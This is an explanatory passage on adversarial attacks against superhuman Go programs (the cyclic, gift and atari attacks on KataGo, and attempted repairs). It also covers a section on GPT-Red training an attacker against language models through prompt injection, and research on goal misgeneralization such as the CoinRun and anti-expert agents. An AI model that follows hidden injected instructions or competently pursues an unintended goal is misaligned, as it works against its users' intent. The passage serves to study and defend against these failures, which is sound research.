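Wang and colleagues hand-coded a defense against the passing attack. They prevented KataGo from passing until its only remaining legal moves, if any, were inside territory it could not lose. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits. The passing adversary lost every game against the patched program.

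The patch created a small new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should leave the area alone. A program that isn't allowed to pass may have to move there anyway. The researchers trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network, and it learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched program but lost to the original.

The researchers got their main result by training a new adversary from random weights against the patched program. This time they started it against very early networks and worked up to the strongest one, then increased that network's search step by step to 131,072 visits. The adversary discovered what they call the *cyclic attack*.

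The attack relies on Go's capture rule. Neighboring stones of the same color form a group, which stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. When the opponent fills the last empty point it touches, the whole group comes off at once. Even a group that covers much of the board can therefore be in danger.

The adversary first places a small clump of stones where KataGo is strong. The clump looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. Over many moves, the adversary builds a second enclosure around the ring, trapping it between enemy stones on the inside and outside. KataGo could save the ring by connecting it to other stones or by capturing part of the enclosure, but it usually plays elsewhere until no rescue is possible, and the adversary captures the ring.

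The capture decides the game because every point KataGo loses goes to the adversary, which shifts the margin by two points. If KataGo leads by 50 points and then loses an 80-point area, the margin shifts by 160 and KataGo is 110 points behind.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analyzed one such game in which KataGo had 1,600 visits. The adversary opened with poor moves, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began building its clump, and at move 74 it began surrounding the ring. As late as move 188, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move. After move 189 the ring could not escape, but the game went on for another 109 moves.

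In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture, so someone monitoring it would usually be warned too late to respond. The adversary's forecasts of the same games change more slowly and are less confident.

When the attack fails, the adversary usually loses badly, because it has given up most of the board to set the trap. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows ten games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. In ten losses that Pelrine examined, the adversary had always built a ring or something very close to one. In four of them it missed a chance to capture the ring, sometimes because its search assumed that KataGo would not defend.

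### How much search helps

The adversary had 600 visits a move in each of the following matches against the original, unpatched KataGo. The last column gives the range of true win rates that fits the results at the usual 95% level:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96% to 98% |
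| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58% to 84% |

KataGo is already superhuman with 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, and are over a hundred times as much search as ELF OpenGo used when it won all 20 of its games against leading professionals.

Search clearly helps the Go program, since the attacker's win rate is much lower at one million visits than at 4,096. The further drop at ten million could be due to chance, because the ranges overlap so much.

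Pelrine also picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win, taken from games it had lost with 1,600 visits. KataGo chose a winning move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. These games came from an earlier adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits. The finished adversary had trained against far more search and set deeper traps. In a sample of 25 of its wins against ten million visits, KataGo's last chance came an average of about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against less search.

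Even a very large search fails in some positions. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits and gave it one billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

More search did not help the adversary in the same way. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and using more than 600 brought no improvement. This fits the view that the adversary wins by steering KataGo into a particular kind of mistake rather than by calculating better.

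The cyclic adversary took much more computation to train than the passing one. It used about 14% as much as KataGo's own training, although it played less than 2% as many games, because each game against a victim that searches heavily takes a lot of computation. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The computation percentages may be slightly too high, since the figure for KataGo's training is a minimum.

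The attack also depends on board size. The adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, where it had room to build the ring. A guarantee about KataGo could therefore be false on a full-size board but still hold against this adversary on a 9-by-9 board.

### Other programs and a human attacker

A weakness matters more if many programs share it, so Wang and colleagues played the cyclic adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponent. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo.

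These win rates are low, and they rest on so few wins that the true rates could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% for one program and 1% to 8% for the other. But both programs played at a superhuman level, and a novice-level player should almost never beat them. Wang reports that the adversary won these games with the cyclic attack. An adversary trained specifically against either program might well do better.

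Pelrine provided stronger evidence by learning the attack from the adversary's game records and playing it without computer help. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Tseng, 2023) describes Pelrine as an amateur, though strong by most people's standards. On the Go server KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available there at the time. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits.

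Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine stones and won each time. A human professional who starts with nine extra stones would almost certainly beat any person or program. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, received two extra stones when he beat KataGo in 2026.

Other players have since used the attack to beat the strong programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The human wins show that the adversary had not merely found one lucky sequence of moves. They also show that using a weakness may not require the resources needed to find it. Finding this one took about a million games against a copy of KataGo, but a person could then use it against a program whose network they had never queried.

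### Why a rating cannot describe the result

The Elo formula turns any win rate into a difference in strength. The adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which gives

$$d = 400 \log_{10} \frac{973}{27} \approx 620 \text{ points}$$

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is rated about 4,500 with only 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. If ratings predicted results here, the adversary would be rated above 5,100, and the best human would beat it less than once in 1,500 games.

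The adversarial program loses to beginners. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played the public on the Go server KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. It was still modeling its human opponents as KataGo, but the researchers doubt that modeling them more accurately would have helped much.

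So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. If $r$ is a player's rating, the three results would require

$$r_{\text{adversary}} > r_{\text{KataGo}} > r_{\text{amateur}} > r_{\text{adversary}}$$

which is impossible. This is the rock-paper-scissors pattern again, with a superhuman program as one of the three.

About 40% of the way through its training, the cyclic adversary consistently beat KataGo's strongest network playing without search, but began to lose more often to a very early KataGo network. Pelrine examined the games and suggested that the early network did not understand the trap any better. It seemed to make many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the threatened group. The stronger network had learned to avoid such moves because they are wasteful against almost every other opponent.

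The match against KataGo with 4,096 visits also sets a lower bound on its exploitability. If the adversary plays each color equally often, it gains an average of 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. Even when KataGo uses ten million visits, the observed win rate gives an average gain of 0.44.

### Which prediction failed

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the experiment, has that title because strong human players can now beat the strongest programs. The conclusion is reasonable if "superhuman" means able to beat every human, but misleading if it means much stronger than humans in normal games, which is how people had used the word for KataGo. KataGo is still as strong as it was against opponents who don't use the attack.

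It is still an excellent prediction that KataGo with 4,096 visits will beat a human who plays normal Go, but it is false that it will beat every opponent. The highest win probability that could hold against all opponents is about 3%. With ten million visits, that limit rises to roughly 28% on the observed results, but the claim that KataGo will beat every opponent is still false.

A prediction of how often KataGo will win on average depends on how many of its opponents know the attack. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of its games against normal players and 2.7% against opponents who use the attack as well as the adversary does. If one opponent in 10,000 uses it, KataGo wins 99.89% overall, a difference nobody would notice. If half of them use it, KataGo wins only 51%. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. Its record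 up to then was accurate, but it was little guide to how often KataGo would win once the method was public.

KataGo lost because its network rated losing positions as almost certain wins, and its search kept choosing moves that the network rated highly. This is a failure of competence, and the experiment does not show that KataGo was pursuing a goal other than winning. An agent that had learned a different goal could lose just as often while evaluating every position correctly, so a table of wins and losses cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure.

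KataGo was far better than humans at a simple game with an exactly specified objective, yet a person with the right knowledge could beat it repeatedly. This counts against what some optimists and some pessimists expect of more powerful AI. Some optimists expect a system that is far better than humans at its job to be reliable at it under all conditions, and some pessimists expect it to defeat every human attempt to outwit it.

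How far this result carries over to other systems depends on what the opponent can do beforehand. The adversary could train against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as needed, and losing had no consequences. People facing a system they cannot copy, or one that changes in response to their attempts, would not have those advantages. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they recommend trying the method on strong systems in other games and settings.

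KataGo's developers retrained the program after learning about the cyclic attack, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained versions of the attack still beat later KataGo networks.

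## Judging whether more training has removed a weakness

The obvious response to the cyclic attack is to train KataGo on the positions it misjudged. If the old attack then stops working, the network may have learned to judge any ring of stones, or only rings like those in its new training data. Replaying the old attack can't show which, because KataGo would win in both cases. A better test is to freeze the retrained program and train a new opponent against it, which is how Wang and colleagues originally found the weakness.

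### KataGo's own repair

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's creator, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. KataGo plays both sides from there as usual, so its network learns from the results which side wins when enemy stones surround a ring. Online players found other versions of the trap, and the share of games started from chosen positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

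This worked very well against the old attack. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that a network from May 2023, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary. The unrepaired network had lost every game it played without search.

Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against repaired networks. This took another 1,155 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day of work by a single V100 graphics processor). *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* estimates that this is about half of what the original adversary needed and less than 5% of the computation used to train the May 2023 network. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games, or 47%, when that network had 4,096 visits a move. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40, or 17.5%, though with so few games the true rate could be from about 7% to 33%. It still won by capturing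 a ring, but it now built the ring near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

With 4,096 visits, KataGo won only 53% of its games against the retrained adversary. Tests with the old adversary would have supported a claim, made in May 2023, that KataGo would win at least 90% of its games at that setting against anyone using a cyclic attack.

In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu gave one reason why such a repair takes time. At first the network improved mainly at judging positions shortly before the capture. It has to judge those correctly before it can learn that the earlier positions leading to them are bad. Until then, an attacker can still win by making the capture inevitable many moves in advance.

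### Three defenses and the new attacks on them

A repair can be valuable without making a program unbeatable. In the final version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues set out three standards for a Go program. The program should not make losing mistakes that a person would avoid, exploiting it should take a lot of computation, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

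The exact definition of the standard about human mistakes uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and may hand a few of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes beginners who happen to spoil an attack by wasting moves to capture stones that are already lost.

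Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo's own training on chosen positions, repeated rounds of attack and defense, and a different type of network. For each defense, they trained new attackers against the finished program:

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
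| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic ("atari") | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The computation figures include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from. None of the defended programs met the standard about human mistakes.

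### Training on chosen positions and the gift attack

The KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024 had trained on cyclic positions for more than twice as long as the May 2023 network. To encourage a different kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues started one attacker from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. This attacker found the *gift attack*, which exploits a rule against repetition.

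Go's *superko* rule forbids moves that would recreate an earlier board position, because games could otherwise go on forever. In the gift attack, KataGo pointlessly adds a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones at once. The rule then prevents KataGo from capturing the stone that took them, because that would restore the board position from before the gift.

The gift is damaging because of where it happens. A group of stones is permanently safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The adversary arranges the position so that the gift lets a doomed group make its second eye. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo gave away two stones at move 344, repeated the mistake elsewhere at move 366,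 and lost by 10.5 points.

KataGo's network receives the superko rule as an input, along with a mark on every move the rule forbids. Some versions of superko forbid a repeated position only if the same player is to move, and would allow KataGo to recapture in these positions. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu reports that the network's predictions here are the same whichever version it is given. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralizes, because the choice of version almost never matters and similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games.

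More search largely stops the gift attack, because the mistake is only two or three moves deep. Pelrine carried it out by hand against KataGo without search, but several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

Search is a weaker defense against cyclic attacks. The cyclic attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained against the December 2023 network still won 27% of its games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against the May 2024 network. At the same number of visits, the new attacker won 56% of its games by building a larger, longer ring.

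The attacker's win rate doubled after KataGo had received more training against such attacks, even though the new attacker had used less computation in total. The extra training probably didn't make KataGo easier to exploit, because the 27% was only a lower limit, and a better attacker might have beaten the December network much more often too. The larger ring was also easier for a person to use. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits with the earlier version, but beat it at 4,096 visits on the third attempt with the larger ring.

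### Nine rounds of attack and defense

If one round of repair leaves other weaknesses, repeating the process might eventually remove them all. Tseng and colleagues started with the unrepaired 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. While training, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

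KataGo's results against the attackers it had trained against made its defense look more complete than it was. In each round, it learned to beat the current attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. After nine rounds, it beat all the earlier attackers in most games if it had at least 16 visits a move. But when the researchers trained the attacker once more, the attacker won 59% of its games against the final program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

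They also trained attackers that were not part of the nine rounds. One again started from the early adversary that did not use rings, and it had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. It still rediscovered the cyclic attack in a new form, which the researchers call the *atari attack*, after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. The attacker leaves many of its own stones in atari while KataGo forms a long ring around them. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring includes *bamboo joints*, which are two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap. A bamboo joint normally holds because, if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can connect the pairs by playing next to that stone.

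People barely notice the differences between these rings and find them about equally easy to defend against, but the trained program did not reliably apply what it had learned about one kind to another.

The defense also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. In the longer version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues report that the original network won 66% of its games against the final defended program when both had 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Wu's much smaller dose of special positions puts less of KataGo's general strength at risk, which matters to people who use it to study Go.

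### A different type of network

The programs known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack all used *convolutional* networks, though for the closed-source programs this is only probable. In a convolutional layer, the values computed for a point on the board depend only on nearby points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. A *transformer* layer can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. If the cyclic weakness came from convolution, a transformer trained in the same way should not have it.

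Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a *vision transformer*, a transformer originally designed for images, entirely on games it played against itself. Training took 563 GPU-days, and they estimate that the program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. *Vision transformer*, a page on their website, describes three games against professionals. The program beat Yilun Yang but lost to Ryan Li after misplaying a complicated corner sequence that had troubled earlier Go programs. It won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid that sequence.

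The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo's convolutional network, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. That is more than a novice-level player should manage, as were its few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of its games even at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting by building a ring.

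Training the attacker took 4.67 times as much computation as training the transformer it beat. Most of that went into training the original adversary against KataGo, but the extra training still took about 410 GPU-days, almost three-quarters of what the transformer had needed. The experiment shows that a transformer can have the weakness, but a larger one with much more training might be harder to exploit.

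### Why the weakness keeps coming back

Part of the explanation is probably that the networks use a wrong rule to judge whether a group of stones will survive. In a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that a network may in effect start at one stone and move along the group in every direction, counting the empty points next to the group. This works if the group has ends. If the group forms a ring, the count keeps going around and includes the same points repeatedly.

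Suppose a ring touches five empty points, and the enemy stones surrounding it touch eight. The ring has fewer empty points, so it will normally be captured first. But a count that goes around the ring twice gives ten, so the ring appears to be winning. Wu thinks a rule like this gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of positions from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it with a more complicated rule.

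Wu tested this idea by editing positions and checking KataGo's forecast of who would own each point. The big errors appeared when an added connection closed a group into a loop, but not when Wu changed other features, such as whether the group surrounded another one. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity in two positions that differ by a single stone, which determines whether the loop is closed. The activity differed sharply in a few places, and training against the attack changed the network in those same places. These results make it likely that the closed loop causes the error, but Wu acknowledges that the exact rule is unproven.

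The wrong rule survives partly because rings are rare in self-play. But after the nine rounds of attack and defense, KataGo had played a large number of games against opponents that built rings, and new opponents that did so still beat it. Wu's explanation is that there are a huge number of different fights involving rings, which vary, for example, in the size of the ring, the number and size of its eyes, and the state of the stones inside it. Once an attacker has found a weakness that works, it has no reason to look for others, so a program that trains against it gets many examples of only a few kinds of fight. The variety of examples may therefore matter more than their number.

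The type of network is a third possible cause, and Wu once thought it was the main one. The transformer result shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, but the type of network could still affect how severe it is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. In tests based on 24 of the games that Wang and colleagues published, the combined network reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. This is encouraging, but it measures resistance to a known attack, and a new attacker trained against the combined network might do much better.

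Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because both players share the same blind spots. Their experiment can't show whether the problem lies in self-play or in neural networks more generally, because the transformer also learned by self-play. To find out, researchers could train a strong Go program in another way, such as against a varied population of opponents, and then train new attackers against it.

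### Evidence that repairs help

Every defense failed against some new attacker, but several increased the computation an attack required. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computation for each percentage point of win rate against the repaired KataGo than against the original. They consider it plausible that much more training of this kind could eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical.

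The atari attack also did worse against more search. It won 81% of its games against the defended program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where its training had stalled. Another new attacker won 91% at 512 visits and then had the same problem with more search. By contrast, once the original adversary could beat the unrepaired KataGo at lower visit counts, it quickly learned to beat it at 4,096. With only these tests, the defense would have looked successful at high visit counts, but the attacker from the nine rounds won far more often there. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety unless several good attackers have tried.

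Defending against a known attack also takes relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, and for training methods that help the defender learn more from each one. They also suggest programs that keep learning while someone is trying to exploit them.

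The most encouraging result comes from language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model together with a varied group of defending models. The attacker mainly practiced *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in material such as a web page or an email so that a model follows them instead of its user's. Training rewarded the attacker when a valid attack succeeded, and the defenders for resisting attacks and completing their original task.

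In controlled experiments, defenders trained against this improving attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one, including on tests kept out of training. OpenAI also used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6, which resisted attacks better than its predecessors on kinds of tasks left out of that training. Variety also mattered, because in early experiments with a single defender the attacker often settled on a narrow set of methods.

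The tests of GPT-5.6 were harder than replaying old attacks, because the attacker could try attacks on the finished model and revise them. But the attacker had learned its methods by training against earlier models. In the Go experiments, the attackers trained for hundreds of GPU-days or more against the exact program under test, and that extra training revealed the remaining weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved."

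### The KataGo networks of 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since the last of these tests. On July 29, 2026, KataGo's training site announced the first official version to support transformers, and on August 25 it added the first transformer networks to the main training run. The site's strongest reliably rated network now comes from this series.

No one appears to have published a test of any 2026 KataGo network against newly trained adversaries. The site's ratings don't measure resistance to such adversaries, because they come from games between KataGo networks, none of which trained specifically to exploit another. KataGo's switch to transformers isn't enough to show that the weakness is gone, since the cyclic attack also beat the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained. But that transformer was much smaller and had far less training than KataGo's current one, so its losses don't show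 how often a new attacker would beat the current one.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved because there are too many unusual cases to cover by adding examples. Users of a current network can therefore expect it to handle most known versions of the trap. Whether it would withstand a new attacker is unknown, but every repaired network that researchers tested against one lost a substantial share of its games, so it would be unwise to assume this one is different.

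## Judging what the agent will pursue in new situations

KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack were failures of competence. An agent can also act skillfully in a new situation and still pursue something its designers never wanted, even if the reward was correct in every training situation.

Policies that act the same way in training earn the same reward, so something other than the reward must determine which of them training produces. This was the case with the maze agent that saw only red doors.

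### Same training, different behavior

Chance sometimes determines what an agent will pursue in new situations. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all started from the same pretrained network and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a final layer, which gives the answer.

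On new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs where a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that one sentence implies another if it contains all of the other's words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on the shortcut will conclude that it does. On pairs like these, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group of copies that used the structure of the sentence and another that treated it almost as an unordered bag of words. A user could not tell from the ordinary test scores which kind of copy they had.

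D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem *underspecification*. A training process is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. If $\mathcal{R}_P(f)$ is the average error of model $f$ on the training distribution $P$, these models form the set

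$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : \mathcal{R}_P(f) \approx \min_g \mathcal{R}_P(g) \,\}$$

Training produces one member of this set. Testing it on more data from $P$ cannot show whether it is the one the designers would have wanted, because all the members do well on $P$.

To see how much this matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They then tested the classifiers on ordinary photographs and on versions that a program had altered:

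| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The classifiers differed in accuracy more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their ranking on ordinary images also poorly predicted which would do best on altered ones. A larger model that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images had a higher average on pixelated images, 55.5%, but its runs still differed several times as much on those as on ordinary images.

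D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with cases where the training data favor a shortcut. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate classifier on the training data had to use them, and every run should show the same flaw. Differences between runs show that training did not fully determine what the model learned, but agreement does not show that the runs learned the right thing, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

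### The wrong goal from a correct reward

The same ambiguity affects goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) illustrates this with an assistant that infers the preferences of a user, Alice, from the flights she has booked. Under Alice's real preferences, a flight loses 1 point for every $100 of its price, 5 for each stop and 3 for flying at night. The assistant instead learns that a flight gains 1 point for every $100, loses 5 for each stop and gains 2 for flying at night.

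| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| $700, nonstop, night (Alice booked this) | −10 | 9 |
| $400, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| $800, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of preferences rank the flight that Alice booked highest, so the booking gives the assistant no reason to change. Now suppose it has to choose between a $400 nonstop day flight and a $900 nonstop night flight. Alice would score them −4 and −12, but the assistant scores them 4 and 11. Its skill at finding the flight with the highest score therefore leads it to book the night flight, which Alice likes less.

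Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be able to do the intended task in the new environment, perhaps after a little extra tuning.

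The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. This happened with every random seed they tried, so separate training runs can produce the same wrong goal.

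An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its score should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A hand-written program that only moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.5%. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. Shah and colleagues tested whether their own agent was pursuing the coin by making the coin invisible, and the agent's reward was almost unchanged.

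Langosco and colleagues also varied how many training levels had a randomly placed coin. A share of just 2% greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The effect is striking because such a small share hardly changes the training reward. If going right misses the coin in 44.5% of the levels with random placement, as Armstrong and colleagues' simple program did, it costs the agent only

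$$0.02 \times 0.445 \approx 0.009$$

or less than 1% of the reward available in training. Once there was any consistent difference in reward between the two goals, training could act on it.

A little variety in training does not always help much. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until it was quite large. Someone who knows only that training was varied would still need to find out how much it varied and in what respect.

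In a different maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers later offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. It would be odd to call either choice a mistake, because the designers had never indicated whether color or shape mattered, and in training they did not need to.

In the last experiment, the agent came to treat a means as something like an end. It collected keys and used each one to open a chest, but only opening chests gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. It was sometimes distracted by the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was already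 carrying.

### An agent that followed a bad guide

Langosco and colleagues designed their environments to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues describe a case that other DeepMind researchers came across in an agent built for a different purpose. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gets a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative reward for each wrong one. During training, a second player that knew the order was often present for part of the game. The agent learned to follow this expert and to remember the route after the expert disappeared.

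In the test, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following it to wrong spheres and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent's input at every step included its latest reward, so it had the information it needed to stop.

With its view turned upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which normally earns a reward of about 0 or 1. Following the anti-expert produced a large negative total, so an agent that stays competent can do more damage than one that breaks down.

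In training, following the other player and visiting the right spheres were almost the same thing. The agent's developers suggest training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns when to follow.

### Whether "goal" only redescribes behavior

A skeptic can object that "the agent's goal is to go right" adds nothing to the observation that it went right. Any behavior maximizes some reward, such as a reward for doing exactly what the agent does, so finding a goal that fits the agent's behavior doesn't by itself help predict what it will do in a new situation.

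Shah and colleagues' definition is partly open to this objection. It counts behavior as consistent with a goal if an observer can view the behavior as doing some task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. But the task must be non-trivial, which rules out the emptiest descriptions.

Langosco and colleagues give a stricter test that compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One explanation is that the agent pursues some reward $R$ from a limited list. The other is that it is a "device", which responds in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

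$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability of each goal or device before anyone sees the path. Under the test, we attribute a goal to the agent only if $p_{\text{agent}}$ is larger.

Langosco and colleagues tried this test on a 20-by-20 grid, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. They generated the paths with hand-written rules. Some paths went directly to where the target had been in training, although it had since moved. These were about eight million times as probable if the agent had a goal as if it was a device without one. Other paths wandered at random until they met a memorized route, and for those the device explanation was about 20 times as probable. The test therefore separated wrong goals from incompetence in this simple case. The researchers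 acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments and that a sensible list of goals is hard to choose.

A more practical reply to the skeptic is to use the goal to predict behavior in a new situation. The CoinRun agent's behavior fitted both "go right" and "go to the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the two by making the wall passable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports "go right".

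The same experiment also gives the skeptic some support, because the agent had no single goal. The training method uses one part of the network to choose actions and another to forecast reward. The first part tended to move the agent right. The second forecast the most reward when the agent stood beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to the forecast.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines goals by what the network represents internally, which avoids the objection but requires evidence from inside the network. It also argues that the distinction matters, using the example of an agent that plans with a model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. Improving the model should make the agent less clumsy in new situations, but if the estimate of reward is wrong, it also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing.

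For someone who cannot examine the network, a claim about the agent's goal is best treated as a guess about its future behavior, and that guess needs tests like the one with the passable wall.

### Attempts at a fix

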